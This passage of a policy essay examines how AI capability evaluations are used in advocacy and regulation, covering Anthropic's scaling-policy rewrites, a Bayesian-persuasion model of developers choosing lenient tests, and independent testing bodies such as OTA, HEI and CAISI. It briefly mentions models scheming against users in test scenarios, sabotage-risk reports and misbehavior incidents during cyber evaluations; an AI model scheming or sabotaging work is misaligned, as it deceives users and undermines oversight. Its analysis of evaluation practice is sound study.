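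The finding mainly concerns safeguards. It shows that determined investigators could get such plans from publicly sold products, and a company can respond by improving its filters. By itself it doesn't measure uplift, so anyone who says the test proves that chatbots have made attacks more likely is adding their own inference.

It is too early to say whether Congress will act on the result or only quote it to support bills that members had already drafted.

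### Why striking results spread

Leicht thinks evaluators have two incentives to produce dramatic findings about capability. The first is attention, because journalists and social media users like to hear about new and frightening things a model can do, and evaluators who depend on grants have reason to supply such findings. A headline saying that a model "could" do something dangerous attracts almost as much attention if it happened in 1% of runs as in 50%, so nobody gains much by measuring the rate carefully.

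The second incentive comes from developers, who often gain from bad news about their models. For example, a finding that a model is dangerously good at hacking also shows that it is very good at software. Developers can encourage such findings through the access they give testers and the results they feature in their own documents.

Z.ai gave a good example in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai warned GLM-5.3 was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Z.ai gave up little by waiting two weeks, and its warning let it tell every potential customer that the model was close to the American leaders. The claim of a large improvement was apparently true, since Japan's AI Safety Institute later found GLM-5.3 more than twice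 as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

An incentive to exaggerate affects which results reach the public, but it doesn't make a particular result wrong. Z.ai could have been both worried and pleased. Leicht expects the incentive to draw effort away from less exciting work, such as testing what models tend to do when nobody is pushing them. He also expects critics to treat evaluations as industry publicity, which would weaken the case for relying on them in law.

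### One result, two readings

In Leicht's "rabbit-duck problem", worried readers of an evaluation quote what the model did, while others quote the test conditions. He thinks each side is partly mistaken. An alarming ability may come with a generally better model and need not make that model dangerous in use. But people outside laboratories also prompt models to do bad things, so "you asked it to" is a poor defense of a model that complied.

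This is a practical problem for anyone writing a threshold. Suppose a law forbids the release of any model that schemes against its users, and testers bring out the behavior in a contrived scenario. One side will say the model has met the threshold, and the other will say the scenario doesn't count. They could agree on every fact about the test and still disagree about whether the law applies.

In the argument over whether Anthropic and the press had overhyped Mythos Preview, both sides could likewise cite evidence published by UK AISI. People who thought the alarm justified could cite the first complete run of a simulated corporate attack, while those who thought it overdone could reply that the simulation had no defenders, or that GPT-5.5, which was widely available, soon did nearly as well.

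Some of the disagreement arose because people were judging different versions of the model. Epoch AI scored an early version of Mythos Preview, and a judgement that was fair to that version could be unfair to the much stronger April one. "Overhyped" also covered several different claims. The British tests showed that the model led its rivals in April, but not whether it could break into a well-defended company.

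A third claim was that someone would soon release an open model as capable as Mythos, before the world had repaired its software. In April, Lambert criticized this argument in *Interconnects* as "misguided open-weight fearmongering". The test of Kimi K3 in July supplied evidence for both sides. Kimi K3, an open model, finished the British simulation only three months after the first closed model did. But in 41 attempts to build attacks on browser software, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in about 20.

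*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says that model's results, too, lent credibility to both camps in the debate over open weights. In late October, after a series of critical software flaws were disclosed, Lambert asked in the newsletter he writes with Brand (Lambert and Brand, 2026) whether he had been wrong about open models and cyber risks. Events had led him to reconsider, and events will probably end many disputes of this kind.

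### When advocacy is legitimate

There is a good case for using evaluations to persuade. A legislature will not take up an unknown risk just because it appears in a technical appendix, so somebody has to argue that it matters. People who want restrictions on open models can cite AISI's finding that the gap between open and closed models has narrowed. Their use of the finding does not make the measurement worse, and it is equally useful to a bank deciding how quickly to replace old software.

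Open methods also let opponents challenge an evaluation's results. ExploitBench is public and GLM-5.2 is free to download, so Z.ai or anyone else with enough computing power can rerun that part of CAISI's assessment and publish their own result. They can't rerun CAISI's private benchmarks, so the best available check on those is a second tester with different tests and interests. The British institute filled that role for GLM-5.2, at least on cyber capabilities.

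Even Hartford accepts that a government may promote its own country's industry, as long as it doesn't call the promotion security research. His complaint is essentially Pielke's objection to stealth advocacy. The complaint fits Lutnick's statement better than CAISI's tests, because CAISI published the numbers, its doubts about them and, in 2026, findings that favored the Chinese companies.

But advocates who rely on alarming results may use up the public's willingness to listen. Developers keep releasing models with worrying evaluations, usually without visible harm, and Leicht fears that skeptics will cite this record when a result does call for action. He wants evaluators, or someone on their behalf, to say whether a finding concerns the model tested or only where models are heading. That would make some results less exciting, but it would also let outsiders check later whether a particular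 warning had been justified.

Honest advocacy can be forceful. Lutnick could have truthfully said that the best American model had beaten DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark, and then argued as strongly as he liked that American companies should not build on Chinese models.

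## When does an evaluation justify a decision already made?

An advocate needs a result that favors her side, but a company that has already fixed a launch date, or a minister who has already ruled out a law, often doesn't. It may be enough for them that somebody ran a test. Sociologists described this use of checking long before AI companies began publishing test results.

### Checking as reassurance

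In the early 1980s, organizations in Britain and North America began to audit much more than their accounts, including medical care, teaching and environmental performance. In *The Audit Society*, Power (1997) attributed this growth to political demands for accountability and argued that people expected more of audits than auditors could deliver. An auditor can establish whether a university has a procedure for reviewing its lectures and has filled in the forms, but seldom whether the lectures taught anyone anything. Many people who hear that the university passed will still take the result as evidence about the teaching.

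Even when the forms are accurate and the auditor is honest, the public can feel more reassured than the check justifies. Michael Power, who teaches accounting at the London School of Economics, has since taken a more favorable view of auditing. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2021) describes how keeping an audit trail shapes the people who keep it, and concludes that auditing does not inherently undermine an organization's values and may add to them.

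Twenty years before Power's book, Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) explained why organizations adopt formal procedures that do little for their work. Outsiders expect the procedures, and an organization that has them gains legitimacy, money and a better chance of survival. If the procedures get in the way of the work, the organization "decouples" the two by keeping the procedures, letting staff work as they see fit, and avoiding a close look at the results. American schools, for example, had to employ certified teachers and offer recognized courses, but put little emphasis on measuring what pupils had learned.

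Meyer and Rowan expected ceremony mainly where outsiders find the product hard to judge. A customer soon finds out whether an AI model writes good code, but almost no customer can check whether it could help someone make a pathogen. So some ceremony around dangerous capability testing is likely even at companies whose staff are sincere.

Power's account suggests looking for tests that are real but measure something narrower than readers suppose, while Meyer and Rowan's suggests looking for tests that may measure the right thing but have no connection with the launch.

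### What developers publish

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. A safety framework is the developer's standing policy on which capabilities call for which protections. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organization GovAI.

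Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, is a fairly typical recent example. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon (the CB-1 threshold). It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon (CB-2). It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misbehavior from very low to low, because of the summer's incidents during cyber evaluations, and released both versions.

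Power's concern applies to part of this. Anthropic reports that METR's testing agreed with its view of how far the model could speed up AI research. This is an outside check on one risk, but a hurried reader could mistake it for a check on all of them. Readers can also misunderstand what a benchmark measures. Casper and colleagues cite a systematic study that found many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mostly tracked a model's general ability. A developer could then report progress on safety simply because its new model was more capable.

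Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.2, released in November, had reached CB-2 by giving teams of experts 16 hours to work on hard scientific problems with the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without it. But no team's report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2.

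Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews most of these cards at length, agreed with the conclusion but complained that nobody had said what higher number would have changed it. He describes the process as gathering a lot of data and then deciding by "vibes". His complaint seems fair, because if a company fixes no number in advance, the figures can make its judgement look more precise than it is. Still, the figures did constrain the judgement, since Anthropic would have found it much harder to claim publicly that the model fell short if the teams had scored 9 out of 10 for feasibility.

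Spelda and Stritecky (2025) are more skeptical in *Security practices in AI development*. They argue that testing tools cannot support companies' safety claims, and that people accept the claims because of the routines built around testing. Testers can try only a tiny share of the prompts a model might receive, and "red-teaming" has no agreed definition. Companies respond to these limits by announcing research programs to deal with the remaining problems later.

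Spelda and Stritecky make a good argument against claims that tests have shown a model to be safe. Anthropic's claims about biology are weaker, and a test can support a weak claim. But when a journalist or an official repeats one of Anthropic's claims and leaves out the words "some uncertainty", it becomes the kind of claim Spelda and Stritecky criticize.

### What choosing the test is worth

A developer that never lies about a result can still gain a great deal by choosing the test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how much, using the example of a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to conduct and must report its full outcome to the judge. The same reasoning applies to a developer and a regulator.

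Suppose 60 of every 100 models are safe, and the regulator approves a model only if she thinks it is at least 80% likely to be safe. Without a test, she approves none, because each model is only 60% likely to be safe. A perfect test lets her approve the 60 safe models and reject the other 40.

If the developer designs the test to get as many approvals as possible, the test should pass every safe model, because failing one would lose an approval and make a pass less convincing. The developer then only has to choose q, the share of unsafe models that the test also passes.

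1. Out of 100 models, 60 safe ones and 40q unsafe ones pass.
2. The probability that a model which passed is safe is therefore 60 / (60 + 40q).
3. The regulator approves if this is at least 0.8, which means 60 ≥ 48 + 32q.
4. So q can be at most 12/32, or 37.5%.

At that value the test passes 15 of the 40 unsafe models, and the regulator approves 75 models in all, exactly 80% of which are safe. No other honestly reported test can lead to more approvals. At least 80% of the approved models have to be safe, and there are only 60 safe models, so the regulator can approve at most 60 / 0.8 = 75.

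| Per 100 models | No test | Perfect test | Developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe models approved | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Unsafe models approved | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Total approved | 0 | 60 | 75 |
| Net value to the regulator | 0 | 60 | 0 |

The last row follows from the regulator's standard. If she is willing to approve at exactly 80%, she must think four safe approvals just make up for one unsafe one. The developer's test gives her 60 safe approvals and 15 unsafe ones, so her net benefit is 60 − 4 × 15 = 0. She has read a truthful report and drawn the correct conclusion from it, but she is no better off than if nobody had tested anything. The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example is in the same position. She knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, yet she rationally convicts 60% of them.

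The result depends on several assumptions. Both sides agree that 60% of models are safe, and neither knows beforehand whether this one is. The regulator knows how often the test errs. The developer can tune those errors freely but cannot hide a result or repeat the test until the model passes. The developer also values every approval equally, even for a model that later causes a disaster. Most importantly, the regulator has to use the developer's test. If she could choose the test herself, or order a second one, the developer's advantage would shrink or disappear.

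*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* drops the assumption that reports are always honest. It examines a sender who can sometimes replace the official report with a message of its own choosing, when the reader cannot tell which one she has received. In the regulator's case, if the developer has a 10% chance of being able to turn any result into a pass, it can still win 75 approvals, but only by making the real test stricter, so that the test passes about 31% of unsafe models instead of 37.5%. If the chance rises above 37.5%, a pass no longer convinces the regulator even when the real test is perfect, and she approves nothing. A developer that wants approvals therefore has a selfish reason to use testers whom nobody suspects it of controlling.

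Developers usually also know something about their own models. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) study an applicant that has private beliefs about its product and decides whether to submit data, so the regulator's standard affects who applies as well as who passes. They checked their conclusions against public data on drug approvals. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. If developers know that a test wrongly passes 5% of bad models, approval is worth $100 million and applying costs $1 million, then submitting a bad model brings an expected profit of $4 million, so some will do it on purpose.

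Real regulators do not know how many models are safe, and in most countries no regulator approves models at all. The calculation is still useful, because weak elicitation produces roughly the errors that the developer in the example would choose. A test done with little effort will pass nearly all models that lack a dangerous ability, but also some that have it. A small team with a launch date will tend to produce such a test without planning to. Readers of a system card are worse off than the regulator in the example, because they don't know the test's error rate.

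### Thresholds that moved

Developers also write the rules for interpreting results. Anthropic used to describe its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety measures kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this as a promise to pause if necessary. Version 3.0 of the policy, effective February 24, 2026, removed that language.

Anthropic (2026) said its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It also thought that one company alone might be unable to provide the strongest protections in the old policy. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's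 *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded it had broken its word. Williams and Freund are more forgiving, pointing out that the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. In the 2023 version, the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", but the second version let Anthropic weaken its protections if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. The promise had therefore always been conditional, though they add that Anthropic did not correct people who thought otherwise.

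This helps Anthropic less than it might seem to. For more than two years the company was known as one that would stop if its tests came out badly enough, and it withdrew that commitment as its models approached the levels at which keeping it might have become expensive. The commitment did more to earn trust than to constrain the company's executives, whatever they intended.

The threshold for AI that can do AI research is a particularly awkward case. As Williams and Freund explain, the old policy set one level at a model that could fully do the job of a junior, remote Anthropic researcher. If a model crossed it, the company would have had to develop an "affirmative case" explaining how it had addressed the risk that the model was pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) stated in the policy's change log that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this level, but that ruling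 it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the level in its new policy and kept only a higher one, under which AI would compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

Anthropic did much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required, though the timing looks bad. On the same day in February, it published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, and the new policy requires regular reports on the risks of all its public models. The company mainly gave up the obligation to show that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It now recommends that the whole industry make a similar argument.

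Anthropic revised other thresholds later in the year. In May it redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to both that threshold and the one for AI research. A company that learns more about a danger should improve its definitions, and nothing in the change log shows that these revisions were meant to keep a particular model below a threshold. An outsider could more easily rule that out if the company applied both the old and new definitions to its next model.

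### Results that cost the developer something

The best evidence that evaluations can do more than justify decisions already made is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic could not determine whether the model had passed its threshold for biological weapons, so it applied its stricter ASL-3 protections. These included filters on users' requests and the model's answers, and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better filters than it would otherwise have had.

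Anthropic followed a rule it had written in advance and resolved the doubt against itself, whereas a developer that cared only about approval would have resolved it in its own favor. By most of the signs that distinguish the roles of evidence, this was instrumental use. However, Anthropic also loosened the strict standard slightly that month. On May 14, 2025, it changed a footnote so that the security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders in general. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

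Test results still affect Anthropic's products. The filters on Fable 5.1 block some harmless work in biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because the model is better at hacking than its predecessors. Researchers who need the unfiltered abilities have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November models. Blocking harmless requests annoys paying customers, so a company testing only for appearances would probably have chosen looser filters.

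In these cases Anthropic still released the model, but the tests influenced how. The main exception is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. This was the year's most expensive response to a test result, and no threshold in Anthropic's policy required it. Williams and Freund note that the February rewrite had removed the policy's references to cyber operations, which had never been a formal category.

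Anthropic is easier to criticize than its competitors partly because it publishes more. Williams and Freund say that no other leading developer explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that outside review is required only under narrow conditions. Outsiders would find fewer inconsistencies in a company that published less, but that would not be evidence that its tests have more influence.

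### A threshold met in November

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research. It based this judgment on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, it had said that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first concerns the company's research as a whole and the second concerns a single model.

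In August, Anthropic had reported that leading indicators showed its progress speeding up by less than the threshold, a factor of two. The evaluator METR had read the unredacted report and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. METR thought the company might plausibly have crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not. Outsiders cannot check the November decision because Anthropic has withheld some of its forecasts, saying they could help competitors.

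Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to rather little. Its plans include keeping central records of all critical AI development, using AI to search those records for suspicious behavior, pursuing ambitious security research, and improving its internal testing of safeguards. Anthropic had already listed all of these as goals in February. Zinner reports that the company is still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

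According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic rewrote its policy in February partly because the old one gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold reached, since a declaration could lead to very costly measures or even a pause. The company has now made a declaration, as one would expect if the rewrite had removed that incentive. But the declaration may also have been easier to make because so little follows from it. Both explanations are probably correct, which makes thresholds difficult to write, because heavy consequences discourage a company from admitting that it has crossed one and light consequences make the admission less useful.

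Anthropic made this admission as a company selling shares, so it had legal reasons to disclose risks, and investors may welcome the news that its research is accelerating. But it also made a less flattering disclosure. In its first filing, on October 26, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward, and a week later it added that this had already happened. Anthropic would not have added this to look good, and the disclosure is a reason to doubt that any developer's tests will give reliable early warning of this danger.

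### Getting used to alarming results

Even honest testing can have a bad effect if people repeatedly see worrying results and nothing happens, which Leicht calls normalizing inaction. He was writing in late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 was new and no country required a model to achieve particular test results before release. Testers knew they had little say, so they rarely recommended anything. They published their findings, and the launch went ahead. Leicht thinks evaluations could lose influence if they become a routine part of every release without anyone deciding what should follow from the results.

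He argues that if the testers' results reveal serious danger now, they should be demanding that companies stop. If the results only show where the technology is heading, then the dramatic reporting is overblown. He believes the second case is closer to the truth.

The dilemma leaves out a third possibility, which describes many recent releases better. A model can have a dangerous ability that its safeguards contain well enough for release. If an alarming result led to those safeguards, the developer acted on it even though it launched the model. Opus 4 and Fable 5.1 both fit this description. Leicht's point is stronger when a company reports a higher risk and changes nothing else. To tell the two cases apart, a reader needs to know what the developer would have done without the finding, which most system cards don't explain.

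Events in 2026 have also weakened his premise. Officials took Fable 5 offline and held back GPT-5.6, so companies can no longer assume that nobody will react. But the officials followed no published standard, and their interventions did little to establish which results should lead to which response.

The habit he describes is dangerous because a run of releases without visible harm is weaker evidence than it seems. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Those successes were one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. At the usual 95% confidence level, nine successes in nine flights are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

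### Waiting for more evidence

A government can also justify a decision by pointing to tests that nobody has run yet. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI, saying that the state's approach had to be "based on empirical evidence and science". Casper and colleagues think such arguments often serve to delay regulation. They print three quotations that call for better evidence before anyone acts, and invite readers to guess the subject of each, which is hard to do. One is from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress about AI.

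The resemblance is a warning, but it doesn't settle the matter, because people have also asked for more evidence about dangers that turned out to be small. A better argument is that the existing evidence is lopsided. Researchers study what they can measure easily, companies disclose what suits them, and an unprecedented danger produces no data until it happens. A government that acts only on existing evidence will therefore systematically neglect some risks.

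Casper and colleagues mainly criticized a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors, which argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence of risk before adopting "highly committal" policies. They found the article's four proposed milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, too vague for anyone to know when they had been reached. They also noted that five of the 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect.

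The two sides had moved closer together by July 2025, when Bommasani and a partly different group returned to the subject in Science. Several of them disclosed business interests. They acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had exploited uncertainty to delay regulation, and argued that governments should not wait idly. They asked governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms afterward and protect outside researchers from legal threats. Casper and colleagues want much the same, and list 15 goals for regulation that would produce evidence. Neither side thinks a government needs proof of catastrophe before requiring a company to run and report tests.

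They still disagree about heavier measures, such as making a license compulsory. For these, the default matters a great deal, as the persuasion model shows. Suppose again that 60% of models are safe, but that the law lets a developer release any model unless officials think it at least 80% likely to be unsafe. Without a test, officials put that probability at 40%, so the developer can release everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender gains from providing information only if the receiver would not otherwise do what the sender wants, so this developer has nothing to gain from a test and might lose by one. Requiring strong evidence before officials can act thus gives companies a reason not to produce any, which supports Casper and colleagues' view that the requirement can be self-defeating.

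Developers run tests under rules much like these because they also have customers, employees and insurers to satisfy, and because some want to know whether their models are dangerous. But if officials block every model until someone proves it safe, they will also keep some useful models from the public, and developers will design their tests so that their models pass.

Another problem with waiting is that evidence about AI goes out of date. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of biological risk and found that more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. If officials insist on a trial of current models before they act, they may never have one. They could reasonably rely on older trials and allow for what has changed since, but they would then be acting on a forecast, which people who ask for more evidence usually want to avoid.

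A request for more evidence is easier to take seriously if the person making it can say which study would settle the question, who will pay for it, and what result would change their mind. The 2024 article gives little of this information. The Science article explains how governments could obtain better evidence but does not say which findings would justify a highly committal law.

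## Whom do the testing bodies answer to?

A developer has less room to choose a flattering test if the regulator can order its own. This helps only if the regulator's tester is free to report bad results. Government institutes depend on politicians for funding and on developers for access to models. Private evaluators also need access from developers, and they depend on donors or customers for funding. Any of these groups could withdraw funding or access from a tester whose findings they dislike.

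Scholars of environmental policy worked on this problem long before anyone tested an AI model. Some concluded that a body giving scientific advice would do better to answer to two groups that want different things than to try to escape outside pressure altogether.

### An agent with two principals

In *Stabilizing the Boundary between US Politics and Science*, the political scientist David Guston (1999) coined the term "boundary organization" for a body that serves politicians and scientists at once. His example was the technology transfer office at the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency. Politicians pay for the agency's research but cannot easily see whether it is productive, so they gave researchers incentives to produce inventions, which can be counted. The office handled the friction this caused and kept the arrangement stable by doing useful work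 for both groups.

Guston took the idea of an agent from economics. A principal gives work to an agent but cannot fully observe the agent's knowledge and effort, so it relies on incentives and monitoring. A boundary organization is an agent with two principals, and it needs resources from both.

*Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) lists three features of a boundary organization. First, it helps people create "boundary objects", which people in science and politics can each use for their own purposes. A patent, for instance, can help a scientist prove that she was first and a politician measure what the research produced. Second, people from both sides take part in the organization's work, often with professionals who mediate between them. Third, the organization is separately accountable to each side.

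American agricultural extension, which brings university research to farmers, shows how accountability to two separate bodies can work. The state's agricultural college employs the county educator, but an elected local committee helps set the educator's program and can recommend firing them. The educator therefore has reason to attend to both the farmers' needs and the science.

A published AI evaluation can also be a boundary object. Researchers could compare UK AISI's scores for Mythos Preview with those of other models, while security officials could use the same evaluation to judge how urgently to warn companies.

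Guston did not think anyone could or should keep science and politics fully apart, but in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (2001) he named two dangers in mixing them: politicized science, and a "scientification" of politics, in which politicians unthinkingly copy the habits of scientists. At the workshop he argued that political intrusion into science need not be worrying, largely because science intrudes on politics in return.

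The evidence for the theory is suggestive at best. The workshop examined five organizations that its members had picked as likely candidates, and Guston described it as a "plausibility probe", not a formal test.

### Relevant, sound and fair

A body can satisfy both its principals and still write reports that nobody uses. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, studied American water management, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. They concluded that information affects decisions only if its users think it has enough of three qualities:

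- **Salience:** it bears on a choice the user faces, and it arrives in time.
- **Credibility:** it is technically sound.
- **Legitimacy:** the process that produced it was fair and took account of the user's interests.

*Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), the group's journal paper, concludes more cautiously that efforts to put science to use are more likely to succeed when they raise all three qualities at once.

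A report can fail because it seriously lacks just one quality. Governments in the UN biodiversity treaty largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because it addressed questions that interested its assessors but not them. The UN's climate panel had difficulties early on because participants from developing countries thought it included too few of their own scientists.

The relevance, credibility and fairness of a test can conflict. If a testing institute lets a ministry choose the questions, the answers will be more relevant, but outsiders may suspect that the ministry influenced them. If the institute shuts the ministry out, it may produce excellent measurements that nobody needs for a decision. Asking developers and campaigners to comment on a test could make the process fairer, but some readers may see it as more political.

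Most users cannot check credibility for themselves. Cash and colleagues found that users judge it "by proxy", from who took part and whether the organization has been right before. Political pressure on a testing body can therefore lead people to discount its results even if nobody has altered them.

### A neutral office that Congress closed

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because members felt they depended too heavily on the president's experts. Representative Charles Mosher complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the executive agencies. Over two decades the office produced about 750 reports and other papers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

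Political scientists generally expected politicians to draw their experts into partisan fights. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, Bruce Bimber used the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to challenge that view, arguing that an institution's structure shapes how its experts behave. OTA's board had six Republicans and six Democrats, and both parties read its reports. According to Guston and colleagues' summary of the research, OTA adopted neutrality as a strategy because it had to satisfy both parties.

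One early director of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) drew up his own list of priorities, hoping to inform policy, and lasted less than a year. John Gibbons, who succeeded him in 1979, refused to endorse legislative proposals, and the office won the respect of both parties, according to Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019).

In 1995 a new Republican majority looking for budget cuts ended OTA's funding. Critics said that its reports took too long and that it duplicated other agencies' work. An essay in Cato Unbound argues that neutrality left the office with few enemies but no constituency to defend it, and that it might have survived by leaning toward one party. That is possible, but a partisan office would have been in danger every time the other party won.

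OTA's history also exposes a weakness in Guston's theory. The two principals that kept the office honest were political parties, and in 1995 one of them controlled Congress and could close the office alone. Two principals make a body stable only if neither can end it without the other. The law that created OTA also gave it little protection. Congress never repealed that law, but the office has had no money to operate for three decades. In 2019 the House voted $6 million for it, but the final act included nothing.

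### An institute that carmakers and regulators both paid for

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), which studies air pollution, came closer to the theory. In the late 1970s, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the car industry distrusted each other's science. In 1977, Congress required carmakers to prove that their products did not threaten public health and told the EPA to ban any that did. An executive at the engine maker Cummins and an EPA official then persuaded both sides to fund HEI jointly, as Guston and colleagues recount.

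Each side contributed about $3 million a year. Both had to approve the board's members, but the board then acted independently. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor. The sponsors tell HEI what they need to know, but one expert committee oversees the research and another publishes a critique with each finished report. Both committees are independent of the sponsors, according to the Health Effects Institute's *About HEI*. In India Environment Portal's *We have to reduce the exposure of people to diesel exhaust*, an interviewee who was asked how HEI stayed unbiased when half its money came from industry replied that HEI takes no policy positions.

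GAO's *Air Quality Standards*, a 1986 audit, reported that officials at the EPA and in the industry considered HEI's work credible and objective. A 1993 review by the National Academy of Sciences also praised the quality of the research but found it lacking in relevance and timeliness. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the work was credible but not salient enough. The Academy advised HEI to work more closely with its sponsors and to worry less about keeping their contributions equal, which would have weakened the balance that made people trust it.

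An AI version of HEI would face harder conditions. In 1986, 24 vehicle and engine makers split the industry's half of HEI's cost, paying roughly $125,000 each, so HEI could have survived the loss of any one of them. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. The carmakers also bore a legal burden of proof that made trusted research valuable to them, while American AI developers bear no comparable burden.

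The biggest difference is access. Researchers can buy a car to study its exhaust, but to study an unreleased AI model without its safeguards, they have to ask the company that made it.

### Money and legal standing

Neither government institute has HEI's balance of sponsors or OTA's balanced board.

| | OTA | HEI | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal position | Created by statute, never repealed | Nonprofit corporation | No direct regulatory powers | No statute sets out its role |
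| Yearly budget | $22 million in 1995 | About $6 million in 2000 | Roughly $80–90 million | $10 million, or $15 million with a loan |
| Who pays | Congress | Half government, half industry | British government | US government |
| Who oversees it | Six Republicans and six Democrats | A board that both sponsors approve | British ministers | The Commerce Department and, informally, the White House |

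Published figures for CAISI's budget differ mainly over whether to include a federal loan. ABC News reports $10 million a year. Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026 because it adds half of a $10 million loan that covers two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. The two outlets roughly agree about UK AISI's budget. ABC News says CAISI has about an eighth as much, which would put UK AISI at around $80 million, while Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times as much as CAISI, or a little under $90 million.

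CAISI is small compared with both the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) and UK AISI. OTA's last full budget was worth $37 million in 2019 dollars, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, though many people in Washington rate CAISI's technical experts among the best in the government.

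CAISI's legal position is weak as well. No law sets out its responsibilities, and neither companies nor federal agencies have to follow its advice. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in June, would define the center's role in law and raise its funding to $20 million. Another bill, in draft, would authorize $100 million.

A statute would help CAISI, although OTA's fate shows that it cannot guarantee a budget. Without a statute, an administration can change the center's mission or give its work to another agency without asking Congress. Some legislators have discussed moving CAISI to another department, such as Energy or State, because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth, which could conflict with warning people about a profitable product.

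### New names and short-lived directors

The center has had three names in under three years, and political leaders chose the last two. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the word "safety" when he re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order, signed by President Trump on September 29, 2026, replacing the term "artificial intelligence". "Super Intelligence" soon appeared in the center's title. Britain's change from "safety" to "security" was milder. Frequent renaming makes it harder for a body to build the record people use to judge its credibility, even if the testing doesn't change.

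Changes of leadership have probably done more harm. In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns was a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to the company. Officials might reasonably worry about a tester's ties to a company whose models he would test, but they should have objected before the appointment. Burns's replacement resigned after a few months. By November the center still had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST, its parent body, was acting director.

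Whatever the reason for removing Burns, his successors have learned that the White House can dismiss a director within days. The companies and scientists who deal with the center have no comparable power. Researchers can refuse to work there, and some staff have left, but this hurts the center without giving researchers a say in how it operates.

### The June order to stop publishing

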